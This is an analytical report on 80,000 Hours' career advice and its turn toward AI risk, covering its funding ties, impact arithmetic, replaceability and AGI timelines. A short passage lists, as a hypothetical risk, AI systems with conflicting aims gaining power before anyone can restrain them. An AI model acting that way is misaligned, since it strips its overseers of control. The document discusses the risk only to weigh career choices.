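# Effective altruist career advice and the push to influence institutions on AI risk

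## What is effective altruist career advice, and who gives it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time or money, and then act on the answer. Since 2011, organisations in the movement have advised people on which jobs to take. The main one, 80,000 Hours, now puts most of its effort into reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Much of its advice directs people to jobs in AI companies, governments, think tanks and specialist research groups.

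### From charities to careers

An October 2026 Agence France-Presse explainer in The Standard traces effective altruism to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that if people ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they ought also to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance should not matter. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do with the money they receive. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10% of their income to fight global poverty.

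Effective altruism can be applied to choosing a career as well as a charity. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk asked what the core of the idea was, and MacAskill gave the examples of asking which charity does the most with each dollar and which career would have the largest positive effect. He considers the underlying principle uncontroversial and thinks the disagreements begin with what follows from it.

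Many in the movement think the career question is the larger of the two. 80,000 Hours' *This is your most important decision* starts from the arithmetic behind the organisation's name: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. For anyone without an inherited fortune, that time is the biggest resource they have for helping others, and a 1% improvement in its effect would justify up to 800 hours of thought. The article uses climate change as an example. An average American who stopped emitting carbon dioxide would save less than 15 tonnes a year. Donating a tenth of a $70,000 salary to buy up European carbon credits, at under $100 a tonne, would cut emissions by 70 tonnes. Working full time on the problem should be worth far more to the cause than that $7,000, so career comes first, then donations and spreading ideas, then volunteering, and finally shopping habits.

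The step from donating to working is the weakest part of this argument. Someone's labour is worth more to a cause than a slice of their salary only if they are good at work the cause needs, and a successful lawyer who would make a poor researcher may well do more good by donating. Effective altruists use the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Its most notorious practitioner is Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and who received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud in 2024. The site menu in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* still lists earning to give among its top paths, though outside the group of careers that focus on AI. Earning to give is also a career choice, so the objection does not refute the broader claim. The advisers also claim that one job does 10 or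 100 times as much good as another, and it remains unclear how anyone could know this.

### Why AI ranks so high

Frontier AI companies are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, makes 80,000 Hours' case that this would be dangerous. Societies have so far advanced only as fast as people could produce new ideas and put them to use. A company with an AI that did an engineer's job could run thousands of copies of it, perhaps many millions, and could set them to designing better AI, so that change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution might take decades or less. Three dangers stand out in the movement's writing:

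- Loss of control: AI systems with aims that conflict with human values gain power before anyone has built adequate means of restraining them.
- Misuse: people use AI to engineer a pathogen, build other weapons or mount large cyberattacks.
- Concentration of power: a small group or an authoritarian leader uses AI for surveillance and persuasion, and entrenches its rule with little chance of recovery.

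The ranking also depends on how neglected a problem is, because a grave danger that thousands of capable people were already working on would not need many more recruits. Qureshi cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. She thinks the true number is a few thousand, because the count covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. By comparison, The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. She adds that the people with most influence over AI have competing concerns, because companies want revenue and politicians face elections. She is fairly cautious about timing, calling AGI within ten years "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)", but holds that even a 10% chance of a rapid transformation would justify preparing for one.

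Many informed people reject the ranking. Qureshi herself names the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell, along with the scientist Gary Marcus, and concedes that there is no scientific consensus on the question. LeCun has called fears of extinction "preposterous". In a survey by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, the median of 2,778 AI researchers gave at least a 5% probability to human extinction or a similar disaster from advanced AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong forecasting records were much more doubtful than AI specialists. Nobody has a track record of predicting events of this kind, so these estimates are weak evidence of the true size of the risk, but they show that the worry extends well beyond EA. It has also reached legislation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that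 California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control.

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* includes some opposing arguments: AI systems may turn out to be easy to steer, researchers may catch problems as they arise if progress is gradual, and several powerful systems controlled by different groups might keep one another in check. People within the movement also disagree. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends EA, told Agence France-Presse that its three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and called the last "the most controversial one". In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode from November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez recalls that she used to hedge when listeners asked whether to switch to AI safety, because many of them were already saving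 children's lives or sparing animals from torture. She no longer hedges, but not everyone still doing that work agrees with her. Among EA's political opponents, many in the Trump administration regard it as a source of exaggerated fear about AI.

Someone who accepts the ranking still has to choose between kinds of AI work. Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more powerful. Technical safety research aims to make the systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. The advisers want more people in safety research and governance, and they worry about capabilities work. The boundaries are often hard to draw because the same companies employ people to do all three.

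### The advisers

80,000 Hours says it began with a lecture in February 2011, when its founders, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, were thinking about their own next steps at Oxford. They presented some early ideas, and by the organisation's account, several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely. It spent about $60,000 in 2012 and, according to its *Financial accounts*, $10.4 million in 2024, including $2.8 million on marketing. It now has more than 50 staff, and everything it offers is free. Its main audience is people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries, and it reserves its scarcer services for those it considers unusually ambitious and high-performing.

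Most people come across 80,000 Hours through its podcast of long interviews or its articles, which include a career guide, profiles of global problems and reviews of particular professions. It also makes videos and runs a job board, which lists vacancies at organisations that the staff think are doing important work. Its advisers had spoken one-to-one with over 7,500 people by early 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* gives a target of roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of that year, from a team of four.

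The service closest to employers is headhunting, in which staff look for candidates on an organisation's behalf. In the last quarter of 2025 this produced 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager contacted and had not previously known about. But when 80,000 Hours advertised for someone to run its candidate database in August 2026, it said that roughly half the people employers eventually hired in its searches had never been in the database. Still, an organisation that finds candidates for particular posts influences who works where more directly than one that only publishes advice.

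Other groups do some of the same work. Probably Good is a smaller nonprofit than 80,000 Hours and advises on careers across a wider range of causes. One of its founders has thanked 80,000 Hours staff for their encouragement and help. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and an online forum, and supports university student groups, where many people first come across EA through a reading group or a talk. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses in AI safety and governance, which newcomers often take before they apply for jobs.

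These groups refer people to one another. *Make your career more impactful*, a page on the movement's main website, recommends 80,000 Hours as the best source of advice on careers with impact. The same site hosts *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which in August 2026 listed a headhunting job at 80,000 Hours among the fellowships and courses. A student might therefore hear about AI risk, take a course, talk to an adviser and find a job, all within a fairly small group of organisations.

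### Who pays, and who is connected to whom

That circle has one dominant funder. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations at about £45 million up to January 2026, of which over £20 million came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Smaller donors include Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Bankman-Fried, who gave before 2017. His trading firm, Alameda Research, gave between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019.

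Coefficient Giving has also been by far the largest backer of the movement's other recruiting and support organisations. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The couple have given more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and much of its money goes to causes other than AI. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a 2026 post on the movement's forum, praises that gift to global health but warns that EA's two largest funders now depend on the same volatile source of money.

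These organisations also share people. Until April 2025, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism belonged to the same parent group, Effective Ventures. The new board that 80,000 Hours announced when it became independent included a senior program associate at its funder, Open Philanthropy, who had once managed 80,000 Hours' advising team; the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism; and a deputy director at the British government's AI Security Institute, the kind of employer 80,000 Hours recommends. *Coefficient Giving*, a page on the 80,000 Hours job board, lists the funder's vacancies below a notice that the funder is 80,000 Hours' largest donor.

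The best-known tie is to Anthropic. Karnofsky, the GiveWell founder, also cofounded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once roomed with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its most powerful models. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the EA movement. 80,000 Hours displays testimonials from former advisees who work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

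Money may soon tie Anthropic and effective altruism more closely. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes staff who plan to donate much of their shareholdings. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and one of two likely main channels for new AI fortunes. Moskovitz and Tuna may already hold a large stake in Anthropic. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled and therefore weak source, they moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025.

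None of this proves that a donor or a relative has ever altered a recommendation. Another forum post, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, argues that the problem doesn't depend on such proof. It compares the situation to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. The drugs may work and the researchers may be honest, but the institute has become less able to report a failure. On this view, safety organisations that depend on Anthropic wealth lose some of their ability to call for constraints on Anthropic, however well the company behaves. There is some evidence on the other side, since 80,000 Hours tells readers that the impact of working at a frontier AI company is "extremely varied and sometimes negative", and that they should probably avoid particular roles. This is a real warning about companies that employ its advisees, but a general caution about AI companies is easier to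 publish than a finding against the company with the closest ties to its largest funder.

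## How does the advice decide that one career does more good than another?

The claim that one job does 10 or 100 times as much good as another rests on a series of estimates. 80,000 Hours ranks global problems by how much an extra worker would achieve on each. It then considers how much a job lets someone contribute and how well a particular person would do it. Most of this reasoning applies to any cause. 80,000 Hours considers forecasts of AGI late in the process, but they can reverse the answer, because long training is of little use to someone who expects to have only a few years to use it.

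### Ranking the problems

The quantity the advisers want is the good done by one more unit of resources, which might be a year of work or a dollar. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three terms. Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved. Solvability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve for each per cent they added to the resources going into it. Neglectedness is the percentage that one extra person or dollar would add. Multiply the three and the percentages cancel:

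good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra person)

In an invented example, solving a problem completely would be worth a million units of good, so each per cent solved is worth 10,000. Doubling the workforce would solve a tenth of the problem, or 0.1% for each 1% added to the workforce. If 1,000 people already work on it, one more increases the workforce by 0.1% and adds 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 100 units. If 100,000 people already worked on it and the other two terms stayed the same, one more would add 1 unit.

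This is why the advisers care so much about head counts. If 3,000 people work on existential risks from AI, and not 1,100, the next recruit is worth a little over a third as much. The uncertainty about solvability is much larger. 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative score for solvability in 2017 with the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. It suggested that this share might be anywhere from 10% to 100% where progress is easy and only 1% where it is slow. For AI the figure is close to a guess, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and nobody can measure how much of the danger an earlier doubling removed.

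The formula is true by definition, since the terms cancel whatever numbers go into them. Its usefulness depends on whether people can estimate the parts better than the whole. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* describes a way of scoring each term on a logarithmic scale and adding the scores, and notes that 80,000 Hours itself urges caution about the results. Caution is justified because errors in the terms compound. If the typical error on each term is a factor of ten and the errors are independent, the typical error is a factor of about 54 in the product and about 280 in a comparison between two problems. Error alone could therefore easily produce a hundredfold lead. The problem ranked first is also more likely than the others to have been scored too high.

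Some errors cancel out when similar problems are compared. Anyone who overrates the importance of future generations will overrate AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, and may still rank those three correctly. But the same error would distort a comparison between AI and malaria, because it raises only the estimate for AI. The method seems good enough to show that a serious problem with a few thousand workers deserves more of them, but it is much less able to show that the top-ranked problem deserves everyone who could be useful there.

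### From a problem to a person

A ranking of problems gives the value of a typical extra worker, but jobs differ greatly in how much they let someone do about a problem. An official who drafts a rule for a whole industry can have more effect than an equally able person who comments on the draft. Personal fit, meaning how well someone would do a particular job compared with others who might do it, matters just as much, because it multiplies the value of the problem and the job. If AI work does ten times as much good as work on another problem, a person who would be a twentieth as productive in it would do half as much good by switching.

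Fit is hard to judge in advance, and Benjamin Todd, the 80,000 Hours cofounder, warns against relying on existing interests to judge it. On an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, he described Jess Whittlestone, an Oxford philosophy student who wanted to go on studying the mind. She tried evidence-based policy work instead, then moved into AI policy and became head of it at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She now finds the subject absorbing. Her story shows that interest can follow skill, but an adviser chose it for a careers book, and it doesn't account for people who made the same move and stayed bored.

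Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials, savings and character that let a person do more good later. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says it can matter more than direct impact early in a career, since junior staff have little direct impact and many years to use what they learn. Character is included because colleagues change people's beliefs and standards, so a job can add to someone's skills while making them less likely to use those skills as they had planned. The advice has no good way to account for this risk, which is a real weakness in any plan to gain influence now and do good with it later.

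### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives saved. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job about as well.

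How much good a hire adds depends on the runner-up. In an invented case, a research group hires someone who produces 10 units of good a year. The runner-up would have produced 8 in the same post, and now produces 5 in a different job. The two people produce 15 units between them, compared with 8 if the runner-up had the post, so the hire adds 7 units, 3 fewer than they produce in the post.

| What happens to the runner-up and the post | Total with the hire | Total without the hire | Difference |
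|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up finds other useful work | 10 + 5 = 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Runner-up has no other useful job | 10 + 0 = 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Employer would have left the post empty | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 10 |

In the last row, the runner-up wasn't good enough to hire, so they do the other job either way. The same person doing the same work therefore adds 2, 7 or 10 units, depending on facts about other people that the hire may never learn. The calculation is also incomplete. If the runner-up's new job would otherwise have gone to a third candidate, some of those 5 units would have happened anyway, and the same calculation has to be repeated for that job.

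The table also leaves out what the hire would have done instead, which is what a person choosing a job most needs to know. The last column is a break-even figure. Someone who could produce 6 units elsewhere should take the job in the first case, where they would produce 1 unit more, and refuse it in the second, where they would produce 4 fewer.

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started. In 2015, it said it had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used the idea to partly defend taking harmful jobs. It apologised, particularly to people whom the argument may have discouraged from working at good organisations, including its own. It now gives three reasons for putting little weight on replaceability: a job offer is evidence that the candidate is better than the next one, talent is scarce, and the whole effect is usually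 too hard to model.

The first reason shows who is better but not by how much. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in $1 million where the next candidate would have raised $800,000. It adds that a small difference in skill can decide whether a new donor gives a million dollars or nothing. That is true of some jobs, but larger applicant pools tend to narrow the gap between the top two candidates. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten applicants is on average about 0.54 standard deviations above the second best, and the best of a hundred only about 0.36. Interviews also measure ability poorly. If interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the expected gap in performance is half the gap in scores. The person chosen from a hundred applicants should expect to be only slightly better than the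 runner-up, unless the job is one where outstanding people achieve several times as much as good ones.

Scarcity is harder to assess because the evidence is mixed. Rodriguez says that many AI safety organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people. Qureshi (2026) reports Todd's example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. Todd offered this as a reason to donate, though, so the shortage may be partly one of money. But in the late 2010s, the movement told people that direct work was "talent-constrained", a phrase that was very misleading according to *The career and the community* (2019). Talented people, especially recent graduates without on-the-job skills, failed to find jobs in the movement and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours published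 a correction.

Both accounts can be right if employers lack experienced people and have more beginners than they can use. A senior post may well stay empty when a strong candidate turns it down, as in the last row of the table. An entry-level fellowship with a fixed number of places will fill them whether or not any one applicant accepts, and those who narrowly miss out may have nowhere else useful to go. The advice to ignore replaceability therefore seems sound for senior candidates, but it is weakest for graduates applying for their first job, who are typical readers of careers advice.

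Effective Altruism Concepts mentions that economists study replaceability through elasticities, a standard tool for measuring how strongly the supply of workers and the demand for them respond to pay. In the simplest market, one additional willing worker raises total employment by the elasticity of demand divided by the sum of the two elasticities (ignoring minus signs). If the two are equal, an extra worker adds half a job's worth of work. The extra worker adds nothing if employers will hire a fixed number of people whatever the wage, and a full job if they will hire every good applicant at the going rate. Small nonprofits that rely on a few donors don't behave much like this market, so the objection about modelling has some force. But an effect that is hard to measure need not be small, and 80,000 Hours is willing to make the harder estimate of the scale of human extinction.

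In the invented case, replaceability moves the answer between 2 and 10, a factor of five. A better defence than any of the three is that if careers differ by factors of 100 for other reasons, a factor of five that applies to most of them will seldom change their order. But it can easily change the order of two similar jobs, and people who have settled on AI safety are usually choosing between similar jobs. In 2015, 80,000 Hours suggested asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, which is still good practical advice and takes very little effort.

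### How forecasts of AGI change the sum

The reasoning so far treats a career as 40 years long. In the podcast recorded in May 2026 to mark the publication of his book, also called *80,000 Hours*, Todd set out three scenarios for AI progress. In the fastest, the people at frontier AI companies are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. That researcher speeds up the design of its successors, and AGI follows in perhaps 2028 to 2030. The middle scenario is the same, except that bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing improvements, further scaling becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

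One school of thought says to plan for the fastest scenario, because the world is least prepared for it and each person's work would count for more. Anyone who turns out to be wrong can find something else to do later. Todd weighed this against how much more able to help a person could become. A student who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government could be 10 or even 100 times more able to help. The student may therefore do better to plan for the middle scenario, at some risk of arriving too late. The senior official has little career capital left to gain and can concentrate on the fastest scenario.

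Todd describes the best year to aim for as the point where two curves cross, one for a person's rising ability and one for the falling value of help. This is a little loose, because what matters is the product of the two, which keeps growing as long as ability rises by a larger factor each year than the value of help falls. Todd's figures of a 10-fold or 100-fold rise in ability over ten years work out to 26% or 58% a year. As a rough test, waiting is then worthwhile if the value of help falls by less than about 21% a year in the lower case, or 37% in the higher. For an official whose ability grows by 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the value falls by less than about 5% a year.

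Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has put a 60% chance on the automation of AI research by the end of 2028. Spread evenly from May 2026, that is a chance of about 30% a year. If automation ended people's chance to help, whether the student should train first would depend on whether ten years in government multiplies ability by 10 or by 100, and Todd offered those numbers as a loose guess. If the forecast is slower, or if people can still do useful work after AI research is automated, the student should train first. The official should act early under all of these assumptions. Todd concluded that most people shouldn't behave as though nothing beyond three years matters, but that they have reason to act with much more urgency than ten years ago.

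By November 2026 the message from 80,000 Hours was more urgent. Rodriguez passed on a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects that would help if little time remains. If twelve months are left and changing jobs takes three of them, including the time to learn the field, find a role and get up to speed, nine useful months remain. Someone who waits a month before starting has eight, and so loses one-ninth, or about 11%, of the good they could have done. Someone who waits a second month loses one-eighth of what is left.

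The arithmetic is right, but the size of the loss depends almost entirely on the deadline. A month's delay takes up 3% of the useful time if three years are left, and less than 1% if ten are. The calculation also leaves out what somebody might do with the month. If a month of careful thought leads to a role that is 12.5% better, eight months in that role do as much good as nine in the first one available. An organisation that believes jobs differ so widely should expect careful choice to be worth the delay quite often, even with a year left. The calculation is a much stronger argument against a month of vague worry, and Rodriguez aimed it mainly at people who had been meaning to switch for years.

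She also acknowledged that the switch may fail. Applicants may hear nothing back, and her colleagues who advise on these moves find that a lot of people drop out once they see how much work it takes. The estimate of nine months therefore has to be multiplied by the chance of getting a useful role, which makes it three months for someone with a one-in-three chance. It also has to subtract the good that person would have done in their present job.

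### Advice to one person and advice to thousands

The ranking formula gives the value of the next person to join a problem, but 80,000 Hours advises thousands of people at once, and that value changes as they follow the advice. In the invented problem above, suppose every doubling of the workforce solves the same additional tenth, a common way of modelling diminishing returns. The first recruit to join the original 1,000 workers then adds about 144 units, and the thousandth adds about 72. If a rival problem offered a steady 90 units a person, the first 600 recruits would do more good on the first problem and the rest would do more on the rival. Advice that sends all 1,000 to the top-ranked problem is therefore wrong for the last 400, even though it was right when they read it. Successful advice also makes its followers more replaceable, because it adds strong runners-up to every hiring round.

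The movement treats its members as a portfolio. In this view, the community should decide roughly how many people each kind of work needs, and each member should take the place where they have a comparative advantage, meaning the one where they give up least relative to others. This may not be the job they do best. Suppose Ana would produce 10 units in research and 8 in policy, while Carl would produce 6 in research and 2 in policy. If Ana does research and Carl does policy, they produce 12 units. If they swap, they produce 14. Ana should go into policy even though she is the better researcher, because moving from research to policy would reduce her output by 2 units and Carl's by 4. In 2015, 80,000 Hours made a similar case for earning to give, arguing that people with an unusual gift for making money should specialise in that and leave direct work to others.

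This is the right way for a group to think, and in principle it deals with the thousand recruits, but in practice nobody assigns the places. Ana knows her own abilities fairly well but hardly knows Carl's, and neither knows how many other readers are about to fill the same gap. An adviser who speaks to hundreds of people a quarter can see some of this and could steer them toward different gaps, whereas an article or podcast gives everyone the same advice. This may be the best argument for giving the advice in person.

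A community that divides its people among safety research, policy and communications is also hedging only against uncertainty about which kind of AI work will succeed. It has no protection if the ranking that put AI first is mistaken. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this risk in its own strategy, calling its focus on AI a bet that might not pay off. An organisation can reasonably specialise when others cover the remaining causes, but Rodriguez explicitly asked people doing good work on other important problems to leave it for AI safety, on the grounds that they could go back once the danger had passed. Concentrating people on AI is the right response if she is right about how little time is left, but otherwise those who left global health or animal welfare will have given up years of useful work there.

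## How did AI come to dominate the advice?

80,000 Hours' best-known early advice was to earn to give. It had existed for 15 years before it asked people to leave other causes for AI safety. Its advice changed in several steps, usually because its staff had concluded that the movement needed people more than money, or that AGI was closer than they had thought.

### The rise and demotion of earning to give

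When MacAskill and Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011, replaceability was central to their case for earning to give. A charity can usually replace a graduate who turns it down, but whoever would have taken the graduate's place at a bank would probably not have donated half the salary. On this reasoning, the banker could do more good than the charity worker, and might pay for several of them. This was slightly scandalous advice to give idealistic students so soon after the financial crisis, and newspapers in Britain and the United States ran stories about it. 80,000 Hours later listed becoming too closely associated with earning to give as one of its mistakes.

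In July 2015 MacAskill wrote that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. That November, Todd urged readers to think more about "talent gaps", meaning useful work that organisations could pay for but could not find people to do. By then Moskovitz and Tuna had pledged to give away most of a fortune worth billions of dollars, and GiveWell's staff were helping them look for ways to spend it. A young banker who gave $50,000 a year would add little to that sum, but a good researcher or manager might make it possible to fund a project that nobody would otherwise have run.

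This argument is stronger for some causes than for others. Charities that hand out malaria nets could still use far more money than they had, and 80,000 Hours conceded in 2018 that the movement's general claim about scarce talent had misled many graduates. But the argument suited AI risk very well. In 2015 few people worked on the problem, nobody knew how to solve it, and extra donations could do little until more people were able to do the research. Demoting earning to give therefore also made the advice more favourable to AI.

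### AI at the top of the list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the risks from AI to a wide readership in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. 80,000 Hours has ranked them as the most pressing problem since 2016. In 2017 it published a guide to careers in AI policy and strategy by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2018 Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, worked with the 80,000 Hours team to write a guide for software engineers who wanted to move into machine learning to work on safety. In 2019 Niel Bowerman, who would later run 80,000 Hours, made the case for building expertise in American AI policy.

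The early policy advice was speculative. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, from August 2024, very few jobs dealt with the most important problems when it first recommended the field, and the work was largely research on new ideas. AI's place at the top of the organisation's list also did not determine how staff spent their time. Their effort on AI varied from year to year, and the podcast went on covering global health, animal welfare and much else. A reader could take the ranking as one opinion on a site with plenty of other useful material.

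The advice on AI was also hedged. In its 2022 profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%. It said it was very uncertain, and was open to the views of experts who put the risk as low as 0.5% or well above 50%.

FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. The movement lost a donor who had been paying for a great deal of work on AI and other long-term risks, and 80,000 Hours lost its most famous example of earning to give. The scandal did not push the advice further towards AI, at least at first. One forum commenter, posting as zdgroff, later noted that 80,000 Hours had moved factory farming and war between great powers back up its list of problems. He took this as part of a wider retreat from the "all-in" longtermism of the FTX years. (Longtermism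 is the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things people can do.)

But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and governments and newspapers were soon discussing AI. 80,000 Hours published full career reviews of technical safety research and AI governance in 2023, and in June of that year it published its first review of whether to work at a frontier AI company. It found that people who agreed about the risks still disagreed about whether to take these jobs, and it gave no general answer.

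In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved governance and policy above technical safety research to the top of its list of careers for reducing AI risk. It gave nine reasons, including that governments seemed readier to act, the number of jobs was growing quickly, and many people with strong technical records were choosing policy because they thought they could do more there. It also argued that AI companies were visibly resisting regulation, that a technical breakthrough would do little good unless something made every company use it, and that rules might allow more time for the technical work. Governance could also address misuse and the concentration of power, which a well-behaved AI system would not prevent.

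The reasons based on need are stronger than those based on opportunity. A boom in policy jobs makes it easier for a recruit to find one, but it also makes the field less neglected, which lowers the value of the next recruit under the organisation's own formula. Still, the timing made the choice look reasonable. That same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, over strong industry opposition. The governor vetoed it a month later.

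### The 2025 decision

The ranking had been in place for nine years when 80,000 Hours reorganised itself around it. Bowerman (2025), by then its chief executive, announced the change on the movement's forum on 20 March, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. He gave three reasons: AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years before; there was still time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed; and 80,000 Hours was in a position to help more people do so. He added that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

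A fortnight later Bowerman described what each service expected to do:

| Service | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Articles | New ones only on topics relevant to AI safety; older ones stay online, with less promotion |
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI |
| One-to-one advice | Much the same people as before, with a higher bar for those mainly interested in other problems |
| Job board | A higher bar for jobs outside AI, and more automated selection of jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare |
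| Headhunting | No change, since it already concentrated on AI |
| Video | A new service, mostly on topics relevant to AGI |

The test for relevance was fairly broad. Staff would ask how much a piece of work helped AI go better, so an article on engineered pandemics could pass if AI made such pandemics more likely. New visitors to the website would still begin with the general career guide, though the guide might bring up AI sooner.

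The podcast changed the most. Rodriguez, one of its hosts, said that only about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 had been about AI, and that this did not match the urgency the team felt. If the show kept to 38 episodes a year, devoting 80% of them to AI would mean about 30 on AI and 8 on everything else, down from 26. Non-AI topics such as insect welfare and global health would lose more than two-thirds of their episodes on one of the movement's most popular outlets. Rodriguez said she was very sad about it.

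The website version of 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* now calls AGI plausible "within the next decade", where Bowerman wrote "by 2030" in the forum post. The site still had the 2030 wording in December 2025, so the difference is not evidence that 80,000 Hours gave the public a milder message than insiders. A footnote now explains that the page referred to 2030 through January 2026. The organisation still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, according to the footnote, but thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and gives neither period a probability above one half. So the staff's forecast had moved later within about a year of the decision, and they kept the strategy. That is defensible if a modest chance of AGI by 2030 is enough to justify the focus, but it suggests that the strategy never depended very closely on the date in the announcement.

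Another difference between the versions does seem to reflect the audience. The forum version had a section on whether "EA values" were still important, and the answer given was "Yes!" On the website, the same section is about whether the shift represents a change in values, and it describes the organisation's values as "deeply informed by the principles of effective altruism".

### The dispute

The reply with the most votes on the forum came from a commenter called Rockwell, who was persuaded that the new direction had value but was still "deeply saddened" by it. She argued that the movement was losing a career adviser for many causes, and that smaller groups could not quickly replace its thirteen years of refinement, trusted name and high place in search results. She wanted 80,000 Hours to keep a lean version of the old service and launch the AI work under another name.

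Cody Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, said the staff had considered a separate website and might still create one. He said they more urgently needed to decide what to do with their existing staff and site, and that the site did not convey how urgent they believed AI to be. Arden Koehler, who led the web team, added that a new site would take time to find an audience. She also thought that a site claiming to give people the key facts for a high-impact career ought to tell them about short AI timelines. Asked later about spinning off the work on other causes, Fenwick said there was no separate part of the organisation to spin off, because the organisation had been moving towards AI for years.

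Part of this was a disagreement about what it means for an adviser to be neutral. Koehler called the organisation "cause-impartial", meaning that it had no prior loyalty to any cause and would back whichever one ranked highest. Its critics wanted an adviser who would help people act on their own conclusions. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, distinguished between helping people do the most good according to their own views and helping them do the most good according to the adviser's. Another researcher, Neel Nanda, thought it far better to be open about where the advice led than to give a "mere appearance of openness". I think he was right about candour, but it does not settle whose views an adviser should follow. Telling people plainly that the advice leads to AI does not help someone who wants to compare AI with malaria.

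The change affected student organisers first. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the group at the University of Chicago, had been sending people who finished its introductory course to 80,000 Hours for career advice. He and his colleagues were already uneasy about how much of that advice concerned AI, and he expected to stop sending people there. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the 80,000 Hours staff, hoped that if the organisation stated its position more plainly, people could at least choose whether to hear the case for focusing on AI.

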